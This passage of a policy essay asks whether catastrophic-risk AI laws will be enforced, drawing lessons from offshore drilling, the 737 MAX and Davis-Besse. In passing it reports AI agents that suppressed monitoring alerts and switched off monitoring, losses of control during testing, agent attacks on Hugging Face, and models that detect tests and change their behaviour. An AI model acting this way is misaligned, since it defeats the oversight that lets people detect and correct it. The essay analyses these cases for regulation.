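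The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance rules, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to reach the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. But it covers all unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and Bonta is also asking the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. Four days before he sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) used the same law against five developers, on behalf of several non-profits including Public Citizen.

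Counting only cases under SB 53 would therefore understate how seriously California takes the dangers the law addresses. But the lawsuit gives little evidence of whether the state will enforce the duty to publish and follow a framework when no attack has made the news.

### Independent audits in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither has an enforcement record yet. Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such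 requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

New York City's experience suggests that Illinois will also have to check the auditors. All 32 companies in the city's review had published a bias audit, but the state still found potential problems with the auditors' independence and methods. An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract may hesitate to report a serious failure. A company could also technically comply with the law through an audit that examines its documents but doesn't test whether staff followed them.

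If the audits are sound, they could show how many developers broke their own frameworks, which enforcement records don't. For example, a single Illinois action against one developer would look like weak enforcement if auditors had found six violators, but adequate if they had found only that one.

Annual audits of every large developer would also avoid the selection problems in the other checks. The city reviewed employers that had published something, the incident researchers depended on failures that had become public, and the Midas Project examined a famous company's documents. Annual audits would include developers that have never had a public incident, the ones outsiders currently know least about.

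## Enforcement before and after disasters in other industries

Regulators see many breaches of data protection law and many faults in bank models every year, and most do limited harm. Catastrophic-risk provisions concern accidents that may happen once in decades or never. Offshore drilling, aircraft certification and nuclear power have long had rules against such accidents, and official inquiries have examined how American regulators enforced those rules.

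Four questions help compare the three industries. Could the regulator see inside the company? Could it stop operations? Who paid for and staffed the oversight? Did strict enforcement come before the harm or only after it?

Like the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, all three cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often inspectors prevented an accident.

### Offshore drilling and the Deepwater Horizon

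On 20 April 2010, gas rose from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the sea, according to the Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama set up to investigate. The regulator, the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service, leased out areas of seabed, collected the government's revenue from them and policed drilling safety.

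The law required the service to carry out annual inspections and some unannounced ones, and its informal policy in the Gulf was to inspect drilling rigs every month. The OCS Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010), an internal review after the explosion, describes much weaker oversight in practice. The Gulf had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities. They rarely arrived unannounced, partly because Coast Guard security rules required 24 hours' notice at some facilities. Several said that operators stopped work in certain areas while inspectors were on board. Inspectors had no standard training or exam, and some relied on company staff to explain the equipment they were inspecting.

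Fox News reported two sets of official figures on inspections of the Deepwater Horizon. Even the more favourable set showed that the service skipped a quarter of the monthly inspections over 64 months. But it inspected the rig three weeks before the explosion, and its report indicated that the blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to seal the well in an emergency, was working properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil rig missed inspections, records show* (2010). More inspections of the same kind might therefore have made little difference.

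The service also reviewed one of BP's riskier decisions in advance, a plan to set a cement plug unusually deep in the well before the rig left. After talking to BP, an official approved the request in less than 90 minutes, according to a passage of the commission's report reprinted in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). The commission couldn't tell what he had done, if anything, to check that the plan was as safe as the usual procedure.

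Staffing explains part of this. A 2007 consultant's report found that offshore leasing had grown by 200% since 1982, while the service's staff had shrunk by 36% since 1983. Inspectors often came from the industry, and many had relatives in it. One inspector arrived at a facility and found that the operator had flown in his brother to act as its compliance officer. Most inspectors interviewed by the review team said that companies often pressed them to report fewer violations. The commission's co-chair, William Reilly, said that regulators and inspectors had "failed utterly to keep abreast" of deepwater technology, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010).

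The service's leasing work conflicted with its safety work. The board heard that some employees' bonuses depended on meeting deadlines for leasing or development approvals. Some environmental staff said managers had toned down the staff's findings to speed up approvals.

The record of penalties for 2009 is unusually complete:

| Step in 2009 | Number or amount |
|---|---|
| Violations cited | 2,298 |
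| Violations referred for a fine | 87 |
| Whole facilities shut down until repaired | 121 |
| Follow-up inspections | 50 |
| Fines collected | $919,000 |

The fines come to about $400 for each violation cited. The maximum was $35,000 per violation per day, while many operators spent between $500,000 and $1 million a day to run a facility. If repairing a safety device meant closing a facility for a day at a cost of $500,000, then by Becker's arithmetic even a company certain to pay the maximum fine for that day would save $465,000 by continuing to operate. The board thought shutdowns were often the most effective tool, because the lost time could cost a company far more than any fine. It could not say whether inspectors should have ordered more of them.

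BP's history shows that a good record on small accidents reveals little about the risk of large ones. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's report, quotes BP's claim that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. In the same period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and a pipeline in Alaska leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil. BP also paid $290,000 after a corroded gas line ruptured on a North Sea platform. Its offshore drilling record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent until the Macondo well blew out in 2010. A regulator that ranked companies by injuries would have had little reason to worry about that well.

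After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the government moved quickly. The Interior Secretary abolished the Minerals Management Service on 18 June 2010 and suspended deepwater drilling in July. By October 2011, separate bureaus handled leasing and safety. In 2016 a court approved BP's $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government and the Gulf states, which included a $5.5 billion civil penalty. That penalty was about 6,000 times what the service had collected in civil penalties from the whole industry in 2009.

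The separation of leasing from safety lasted less than 15 years. In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the two bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The merger gives safety regulators less independence, although the commission had wanted them to have more. Senior Democrats had asked for an investigation of the plan, which they said could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). In August the new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was about to leave for Halliburton (Patteson (2026), in *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*), which had supplied the cement for the Macondo well. His move doesn't show that he was lenient, and it is too early to know whether inspections have suffered.

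### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers in the United States. The law lets the FAA delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer. At Boeing, a unit of company employees decides whether parts of a design meet the safety rules and approves them on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays these employees and manages their careers. The unit had about 1,500 members at the time of the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that supervised it had a few dozen employees.

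The practical argument for delegation is that Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than outsiders can, and that air travel had become extremely safe under this system. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Because the aircraft was the twelfth version of the 737, the FAA amended an existing certificate and concentrated its review on what had changed. One change was MCAS, software that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

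In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 (JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020)).

A congressional inquiry blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Good Morning America reported the committee's preliminary finding that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, which reduced both the FAA's scrutiny and the need for pilot training. The FAA could in principle ask about anything, but what it examined closely depended on how Boeing described the system.

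The committee also criticised the position of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. But more government engineers would not have solved everything, because FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot. The committee's Democratic majority prepared the report. The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, denied that the certification system was broken but conceded that it could improve. Boeing said it had "learned many hard lessons" (Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020)).

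The FAA had fined Boeing before the crashes. In 2015 the company paid $12 million, roughly an hour's revenue, to settle several cases and promised to improve its compliance. In 2021 the FAA collected another $5.4 million because the company hadn't kept all its promises.

The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash. Instead, in November 2018, it ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, and it expected Boeing to correct the software. An internal FAA analysis from December estimated that, without a correction, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the aircraft fly until 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China and the EU had grounded it.

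The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing around $20 billion. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Only $243.6 million of that was a fine, and most of the rest compensated airlines and victims' families.

In December 2020, Congress changed the rules for delegating FAA certification work to manufacturers' employees but kept the practice. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf and to give them FAA advisers. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and supervisors who interfere with the delegated work can face civil penalties. The FAA had already taken back the final sign-off on each new 737 MAX from Boeing in 2019, and it began to share that task with the company again in September 2025.

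The FAA acted much faster in January 2024, when a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day and capped Boeing's production later that month. But neither its inspectors nor Boeing's had noticed that the panel left the factory without the bolts meant to hold it in place.

### Nuclear power and Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has much closer access to the companies it regulates. Since 1978 it has posted resident inspectors, who are government employees, to work at nuclear plants every day. The NRC limits how many years they can stay at one site so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff.

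Each reactor's licence contains detailed technical conditions. If the operator can't meet certain conditions, such as a limit on leaks, it must shut the reactor down within a set number of hours without waiting for an order. In 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to grade inspection findings by their effect on risk, from green through white and yellow to red. A worse grade brings more inspections and, in serious cases, can lead to a shutdown. Operators' fees cover nearly all of the NRC's budget.

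The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is a reason to doubt that this system is enough. The nozzles that held the control rod mechanisms passed through the reactor's steel lid. If a nozzle cracked, cooling water could leak out, and the boric acid in it could eat away the lid. The NRC had already considered this danger in 1993, when it accepted the industry's view that operators would notice a leak before it did much damage, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014).

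In August 2001, after another plant found a dangerous kind of crack in its nozzles, the NRC asked operators about theirs. It wanted the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, asked to wait until it next refuelled the reactor, arguing that this would limit its workers' exposure to radiation. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company money had strongly influenced the decision, which the NRC's chairman disputed.

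In March 2002, during the delayed inspection and repairs, a nozzle tipped sideways because acid had eaten through the lid's structural steel around it. Only a stainless steel lining about 9.5 millimetres thick was holding back the pressure, and it was not designed to do so. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and depended on its emergency systems. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* reports that an NRC official believed those systems would have averted a disaster if they worked properly.

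The resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout. Boric acid had clogged air filters and built up on cooling equipment, and in 2000 staff had photographed large deposits on the lid. An NRC task force judged that the damage was preventable and that the agency had failed to put together information it already had. The company had also misled the regulator. According to the Department of Justice, its indictment accused three people of claiming that inspections had covered areas nobody could have inspected, and two of them of supplying photographs with false captions.

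The NRC responded severely once it knew about the cavity. It kept the plant shut for two years, until FirstEnergy had replaced the lid and changed how it managed safety. In May 2003 it issued a final red finding. In April 2005 it proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history, of which $5 million was for restarting the reactor in May 2000 without dealing with the leak (ENR). The company paid in full, and in January 2006 it agreed to pay another $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects to avoid prosecution. Courts convicted two of the three people accused and sentenced them to probation and fines of $7,500 and $4,500.

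By most accounts, the shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity. The NRC's record fine was less than 1% of that.

The NRC then ordered all plants at risk of the same corrosion to inspect their lids regularly. It also began checking every three years whether operators had kept a sample of their promises, and set a target of filling resident inspectors' posts at least 90% of the time. In 2010, one of the new lid inspections revealed cracks in the nozzles of Davis-Besse's replacement lid. The NRC believes these could have led to damage like that of 2002 if they had gone undetected.

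### The three cases compared

| Question | Offshore drilling | Aircraft certification | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the regulator see inside? | Yes, but with few and poorly trained inspectors | Partly; it relied on Boeing's descriptions and staff | Yes, every day, but it missed warnings and received false information |
| Could it stop operations? | Yes, and it shut down 121 facilities in 2009 | Yes, but it waited for a second crash | Yes, but it first agreed to a delay |
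| Who paid for and staffed oversight? | The government; inspectors often came from the industry | The government paid the FAA; Boeing paid the people who did delegated checks | Operators' fees; government inspectors |
| When did strict enforcement come? | Mostly after 11 deaths | Mostly after 346 deaths | After severe damage but before anyone was hurt |

All three regulators had the legal power to stop operations, but none used it in time against the fault that mattered. The AI Office can likewise require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The cases suggest that having such a power is easier than using it, which requires a regulator to understand the danger and be willing to impose a large, certain cost to prevent a harm that probably won't happen.

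Suppose that closing a plant for six weeks costs $45 million, and that leaving it open carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident costing $100 billion. The expected loss from leaving it open is $100 million, so the regulator should close it. But if the regulator lets it run, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that nothing will go wrong and the decision will look sensible. Officials who repeatedly keep plants open in such cases will build up years of apparent evidence that they were right.

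Halted operations cost Boeing and FirstEnergy far more than the regulators' fines did, and the offshore review also rated shutdowns above fines. That cost may be why regulators hesitated to stop operations. A $35,000 fine is easy to impose but deters little, while an order that costs a company $1 million a day invites complaints to managers and politicians.

The effect of funding is harder to identify. Industry money paid for both the NRC's inspectors and Boeing's delegated staff, but the NRC's inspectors didn't work for the companies they checked. That seems better than Boeing's arrangement, but it didn't stop the NRC from worrying about a company's costs. The three cases differ in too many ways to show how much it helped.

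### Nuclear enforcement without a disaster

The NRC's routine enforcement is the best evidence that a regulator can enforce rules meant to prevent rare accidents before one happens. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to close because control room operators had been sleeping on duty, although nobody had been hurt. The plant stayed closed for two years, and the NRC fined the company that ran it $1.25 million. In May 2011 it issued a red finding to the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama over a failed valve in a system needed to cool the reactor only in certain emergencies, which led to many more inspections.

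Most findings are far less serious. The NRC grades them green, and the operator corrects the fault without a fine, much as a bank does after a private letter from its examiners. But the NRC publishes most of its safety findings, so outsiders can see which duties inspectors check and how often plants fall short.

This system developed partly in response to an accident. The NRC had begun to post resident inspectors a year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but it expanded the programme afterwards. Public fear of radiation also gave the NRC political support that few regulators have. And the job was manageable, since the country had about 100 reactors in 2002, compared with the 3,000 facilities that 55 inspectors had to cover in the Gulf.

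Inspectors in all three industries also had engineering knowledge that AI regulators lack. Nuclear engineers knew that boric acid corrodes steel and how thick the reactor lid was supposed to be. Aviation had established methods for working out what happens when a sensor fails. Drillers knew how wells blow out. AI has no comparable standard for estimating how likely a model is to escape its developer's control, or for deciding what test result should stop its release. A resident inspector at an AI company could read internal reports and watch tests, but would often have no agreed limit at which to order a halt. Davis-Besse had a clear limit, since the plant's licence allowed no leak through the reactor's pressure boundary, yet the reactor ran with one for years.

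## Does the record predict how catastrophic-risk rules will be enforced?

AI regulators have less access than the nuclear inspectors at Davis-Besse had, and vaguer rules to enforce, so a pessimist can expect catastrophic-risk provisions to fare worse. The argument goes like this:

1. Regulators act mainly on breaches that are visible, frequent, complained of and easy to prove.
2. Breaches of catastrophic-risk provisions are hidden, rare, without victims until it is too late, and disputed among experts.
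3. Regulators will treat these provisions much as they have treated other duties.
4. Catastrophic-risk provisions will therefore go largely unenforced.

People who make this argument often leave the third premise out, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Several authors defend parts of the argument. Rost (2026) comes closest to defending all of it, in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. He compares six ways of governing AI, from court rulings on sentencing software to the voluntary promises of leading developers. If a company keeps a sentencing formula secret, a court can order it to disclose the formula. But recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that even full access to a model and its training logs doesn't solve that problem. He rated the six cases alone, and he warns that comparing them can't separate the effect of more capable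 AI from the effect of weaker institutions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes the narrower point that regulators have no reliable way of their own to learn which systems a company uses internally, or what those systems can do. Neither work predicts that the rules will go unenforced.

### Testing the premises

The claim about which breaches draw action fits the GDPR record well. Braithwaite (1989), in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, suggests one mechanism. When a regulator relies mostly on punishment, companies look for loopholes and the state writes more specific rules to close them. Regulators then increasingly focus on "specific, simple, visible violations" and neglect deeper problems.

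The premise has exceptions. Aena was fined for the poor quality of a document, nuclear inspectors issued a red finding over a valve that had caused no injuries, and bank examiners wrote private letters about untested models. In each case the regulator could see the company's records or facilities. The premise therefore fits regulators that wait for cases better than those that inspect.

The second premise makes four claims, and "rare" is the weakest. Breaches of catastrophic-risk rules can be common even if catastrophes are rare, because a developer can skip a required test or contain an agent carelessly many times without causing a disaster. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing. Some of these may not have broken any law, but they still give a regulator many incidents to investigate.

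Victims sometimes appear before a catastrophe happens. Hugging Face noticed an attack on it that fell far short of one. Such near misses can start a case, much as data leaks do under the GDPR.

"Hidden" is the best supported of the four. Even a developer may not see everything its systems do. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A company in that position could report honestly and still leave out the worst incidents.

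Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in bad rules if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53's publishing and reporting duties are supposed to ease that dilemma by producing evidence. So far they have made missing documents much easier to find than missing safety work. Before the law took effect, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) noted that outsiders often couldn't tell whether companies followed their own frameworks, and publishing a framework doesn't by itself show whether a company follows it.

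Expert disagreement matters less when a company skipped an evaluation it had promised, because a regulator can prove this without proving that the model was dangerous. The disagreement becomes a serious obstacle when the company ran the evaluation but the regulator considers it inadequate.

### If regulators don't act, who will?

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares lawsuits after an accident with safety rules set beforehand as ways of controlling dangerous activities. Shavell argues that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for all the harm, whether it would be sued at all, and how much each system costs to run.

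Suppose a developer has €50 billion in assets, and one of its models has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing €1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is €1 billion a year. But the company can pay at most €50 billion, so its expected liability is only €50 million. If victims have an even chance of winning, this drops to €25 million. A company that counted only its own losses would spend up to €25 million a year on removing the danger, although society would gain from spending up to €1 billion.

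On those grounds, catastrophic AI risk should be regulated. But developers know far more about their models than officials do, which Shavell considers a reason to favour liability. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he finds that neither method is adequate alone and that using both is generally better.

Shavell explains when regulation is needed but doesn't predict whether regulators will enforce it. His work supports the pessimists because it gives a reason to expect regulators to know too little and shows why lawsuits would fill only part of the gap regulators left. Insurers could fill some of it by requiring precautions from the developers they cover. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), however, insurance depends largely on liability law, so it also works poorly for rare, very large losses and for harms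 whose cause nobody can trace.

### Symbols of compliance and political pressure

Regulators might also enforce the rules in a way that changes little. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues studied how American employers and courts treated antidiscrimination law. Grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies became symbols of compliance, first inside companies and then in court, where judges deferred to them. An employer could look compliant because it had a procedure, even if the procedure did little about discrimination. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) describes this deference as part of a wider process in which employers' responses to the law reshape what it means.

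Safety frameworks are prone to the same problem. The legal duties are vague, there is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, and the companies' own staff are the first to define what counts as adequate. A regulator could check only that each developer has a framework. The problem may even be worse than in employment law, where employees can sue over how an employer treated them, because nobody can sue over a disaster that hasn't happened. Still, regulators don't always defer to companies. The Spanish data protection authority rejected Aena's assessments, and the AI Office refused to accept the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered as sufficient.

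Political pressure can weaken a law before anyone enforces it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers dropped safety and liability provisions from SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. Pressure on regulators is harder to observe because they can scale back oversight without any change in the law, as bank regulators did when they withdrew SR 11-7.

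Such changes can reverse quickly. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Reagan. By 1982 its enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen to 27% of their 1977 peak. After a public backlash, they rose in two years to 30% above that peak. But voters can see pollution while it is still getting worse, whereas the backlash over catastrophic AI risk might come only after the catastrophe.

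### A few companies and rising sanctions

The new catastrophic-risk provisions cover few companies, so regulators may not treat them like older duties. Officials can read every safety framework from ten developers, while no data protection authority could read every impact assessment in its country. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected the EU's high regulatory capacity to reduce the chance that its AI rules would be hard to enforce. The AI Office's slow recruitment makes that look optimistic. Still, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey that leaves out the United States and China, found that eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office could act on its findings.

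Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that enforcement involves more than punishment. They recommend a "tit-for-tat" strategy, in which a regulator starts by cooperating, punishes a company that cheats, and forgives it once it complies again. Braithwaite pictures the sanctions as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the wide base, where officials try persuasion. The higher levels are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and, at the top, the loss of a licence. Companies cooperate at the base partly because they know the regulator can impose these harsher sanctions.

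On this view, talks backed by credible penalties are a form of enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls in the Second World War. He thought 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably comply, but only if the evaders faced a credible threat.

The AI Office's steps since August fit the pyramid because it moved from voluntary documents to formal requests backed by fines. The Commission began similarly under the Digital Services Act. Christoph says it opened proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, but fined nobody in the first year. He believes platforms took the law more seriously as a result.

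In another of the book's proposals, "enforced self-regulation", companies write their own rules, a public body approves them, and the state punishes serious failures to follow them. SB 53 is similar, except that it doesn't require a public body to approve the rules.

The pyramid works only if the regulator notices cheating. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, ask how useful it is to a regulator that is poor at detection and slow to move its staff. Catastrophic risk makes this harder, because under tit-for-tat the regulator responds only after a company has cheated once. Filing a report late does little harm, but a single release of a model that helps someone build a biological weapon may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Rising sanctions therefore suit the many smaller duties that come before a release better than the decision to release.

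### What years without a case can show

By early December 2026, neither the AI Office nor California had announced a fine under these provisions. Even a regulator willing to enforce them might go years without acting. Suppose such a regulator would act on a serious breach once every five years on average. If the actions occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−t/5), which is about 37% for five years.

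Now suppose that an observer starts with even odds between this willing regulator and one that never acts. After five empty years, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the regulator never acts:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37) ≈ 73%

| Time without any action | Chance of this with a willing regulator | Probability that the regulator never acts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 52% |
| 5 years | 37% | 73% |
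| 10 years | 14% | 88% |
| 15 years | 5% | 95% |

The AI Office's first four months should therefore barely change anyone's opinion. Years of inaction on a common breach would be much stronger evidence that a regulator is unwilling to act. If a willing regulator would act twice a year on average, the chance of it taking no action in five years would be about 1 in 22,000.

Known breaches are more informative than the passage of time. Suppose a willing regulator would act on 60% of the serious breaches it knew about. The chance that it would ignore three in a row is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so seeing a regulator ignore three would raise the probability that it never acts from 50% to 94%. If no breaches were known, reaching 94% would take almost 14 years without enforcement.

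This calculation leaves out a third kind of regulator, one whose threats work so well that it rarely has to carry them out. Braithwaite reports a study of 96 Australian agencies, some of which had enormous powers they almost never used, such as the central bank's power to take over other banks and the broadcasting regulator's power to close a station. It wasn't possible to tell from the data whether these agencies achieved their goals, so they may have been inactive because their threats worked or because they were timid.

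Even when a regulator is correctly judged unwilling to enforce its rules, that can be a poor guide to how it will enforce them later. Ayres and Braithwaite found that the American workplace safety regulator imposed four penalties above $100,000 under President Carter, none in Reagan's first term and 57 in his second. At Carter's rate of one a year, the chance of four years without one would have been only about 2%, so the regulator had probably become less willing to impose large penalties, but nobody could have predicted the later 57 from its record in those four years.

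### Three separate predictions

"The rules will go unenforced" can mean at least three things, and different evidence bears on each.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators will enforce paperwork duties | Orders or fines over missing frameworks, summaries or reports, with no accident involved | Clear omissions that regulators know about and leave alone for a year or more |
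| Regulators will enforce substantive duties after an incident | A decision that a company assessed risks badly or failed to secure a model, with required changes | Investigations of serious incidents that end in nothing, or only in a charge of late paperwork |
| A regulator will stop a dangerous release before harm | An order to delay or restrict a model because of test results, before any accident | A release that goes ahead although the regulator knew the risk was above an agreed limit |

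Enforcement of paperwork is the most likely of the three. Outsiders can see many of the omissions, and the AI Office has already asked companies about missing training-data summaries. But California has announced no penalty over the risk tiers that OpenAI didn't publish. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A state could therefore enforce much of its law without ever judging whether a model was safe.

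Enforcement after an incident has begun, though not yet under the catastrophic-risk provisions. California opened a formal investigation in August, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued OpenAI less than four months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the attorney general makes a substantive complaint, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security. The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. But the suit relies on general state law, and no court has ruled on it. A decision against a developer under Article 55 would be much better evidence of how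 catastrophic-risk rules will be enforced.

No regulator is known to have used catastrophic-risk provisions to stop a release. In the nearest case, Google postponed Bard after Ireland's regulator asked about its impact assessment, but that concerned privacy. Successful enforcement would also be hard to recognise, because a company may delay a model after private talks without the public knowing, and nobody can prove that a blocked model would have caused harm. The fairest test is whether the regulator set a limit in advance and acted when a model crossed it.

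The argument that regulators will fail to enforce the rules is strongest when they must act before any harm occurs. A regulator that waits for complaints and victims will be too late to prevent a catastrophe, and the offshore, aviation and nuclear cases give little reason to expect officials to order an expensive halt on uncertain evidence. The argument is weak for paperwork rules, because breaches of those are visible, fairly frequent and easy to prove.

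### Remedies and their weaknesses

Independent audits would show whether developers follow their own frameworks, which is what outsiders most need to know and can't currently see. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that by 2025 Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission such reviews. The main objection is that auditors may not be independent, a doubt that also arose under Local Law 144. A clean report could also become another of the symbols of compliance that Edelman describes. Letting the regulator choose the auditor would make the auditor less dependent on the company.

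Whistleblower channels cost much less, and they can expose a skipped test or a misleading report that managers want to hide. But employees may well stay silent if they aren't sure the law protects them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who it protects and weakened other safeguards. Employees also can't report an escape that the company's monitoring missed.

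Resident inspectors could watch internal use of models, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies as a blind spot. But they may be captured, meaning that they come to share the company's interests. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that policies that encourage cooperation also encourage capture and corruption, and propose giving citizens' groups a formal part in oversight. That would be difficult inside an AI laboratory, where much of what an inspector sees would be secret for security reasons. The pool of experts is also small. People who worked on or advised Ziosi and colleagues' report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports. An inspector may likewise go on to work for the company they inspected, though such moves don't prove bias.

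Licensing deals most directly with dangerous releases, because a company would have to show that its model was safe before selling it, and the regulator would no longer need to discover a breach and win a case first. Rost rates the American system for approving medical AI as strong on accountability, and by early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices, none of which used generative AI. That points to the main objection, that officials can't sensibly approve or refuse a general-purpose model without an agreed safety test. Revoking a licence is also hard, so a licensing system would need milder sanctions as well. Braithwaite observes that closing a television station is so drastic that the threat loses credibility, and the same would be true of withdrawing a model that millions of people use at work.

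Fees from developers would address the shortage of staff. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, concedes that his approach needs a "big stick" and that big sticks are expensive. For AI, the cost is small compared with the industry's revenue. If 160 specialists cost €150,000 each, the annual bill is €24 million, and ten developers splitting it equally would each pay €2.4 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is about 0.01%. But a regulator may hesitate to offend a company that supplies a tenth of its budget. A fee fixed by law, which a company can't withhold or renegotiate, would weaken that influence. Even then, the money would help only if the regulator wants to act and lacks the staff to do so.
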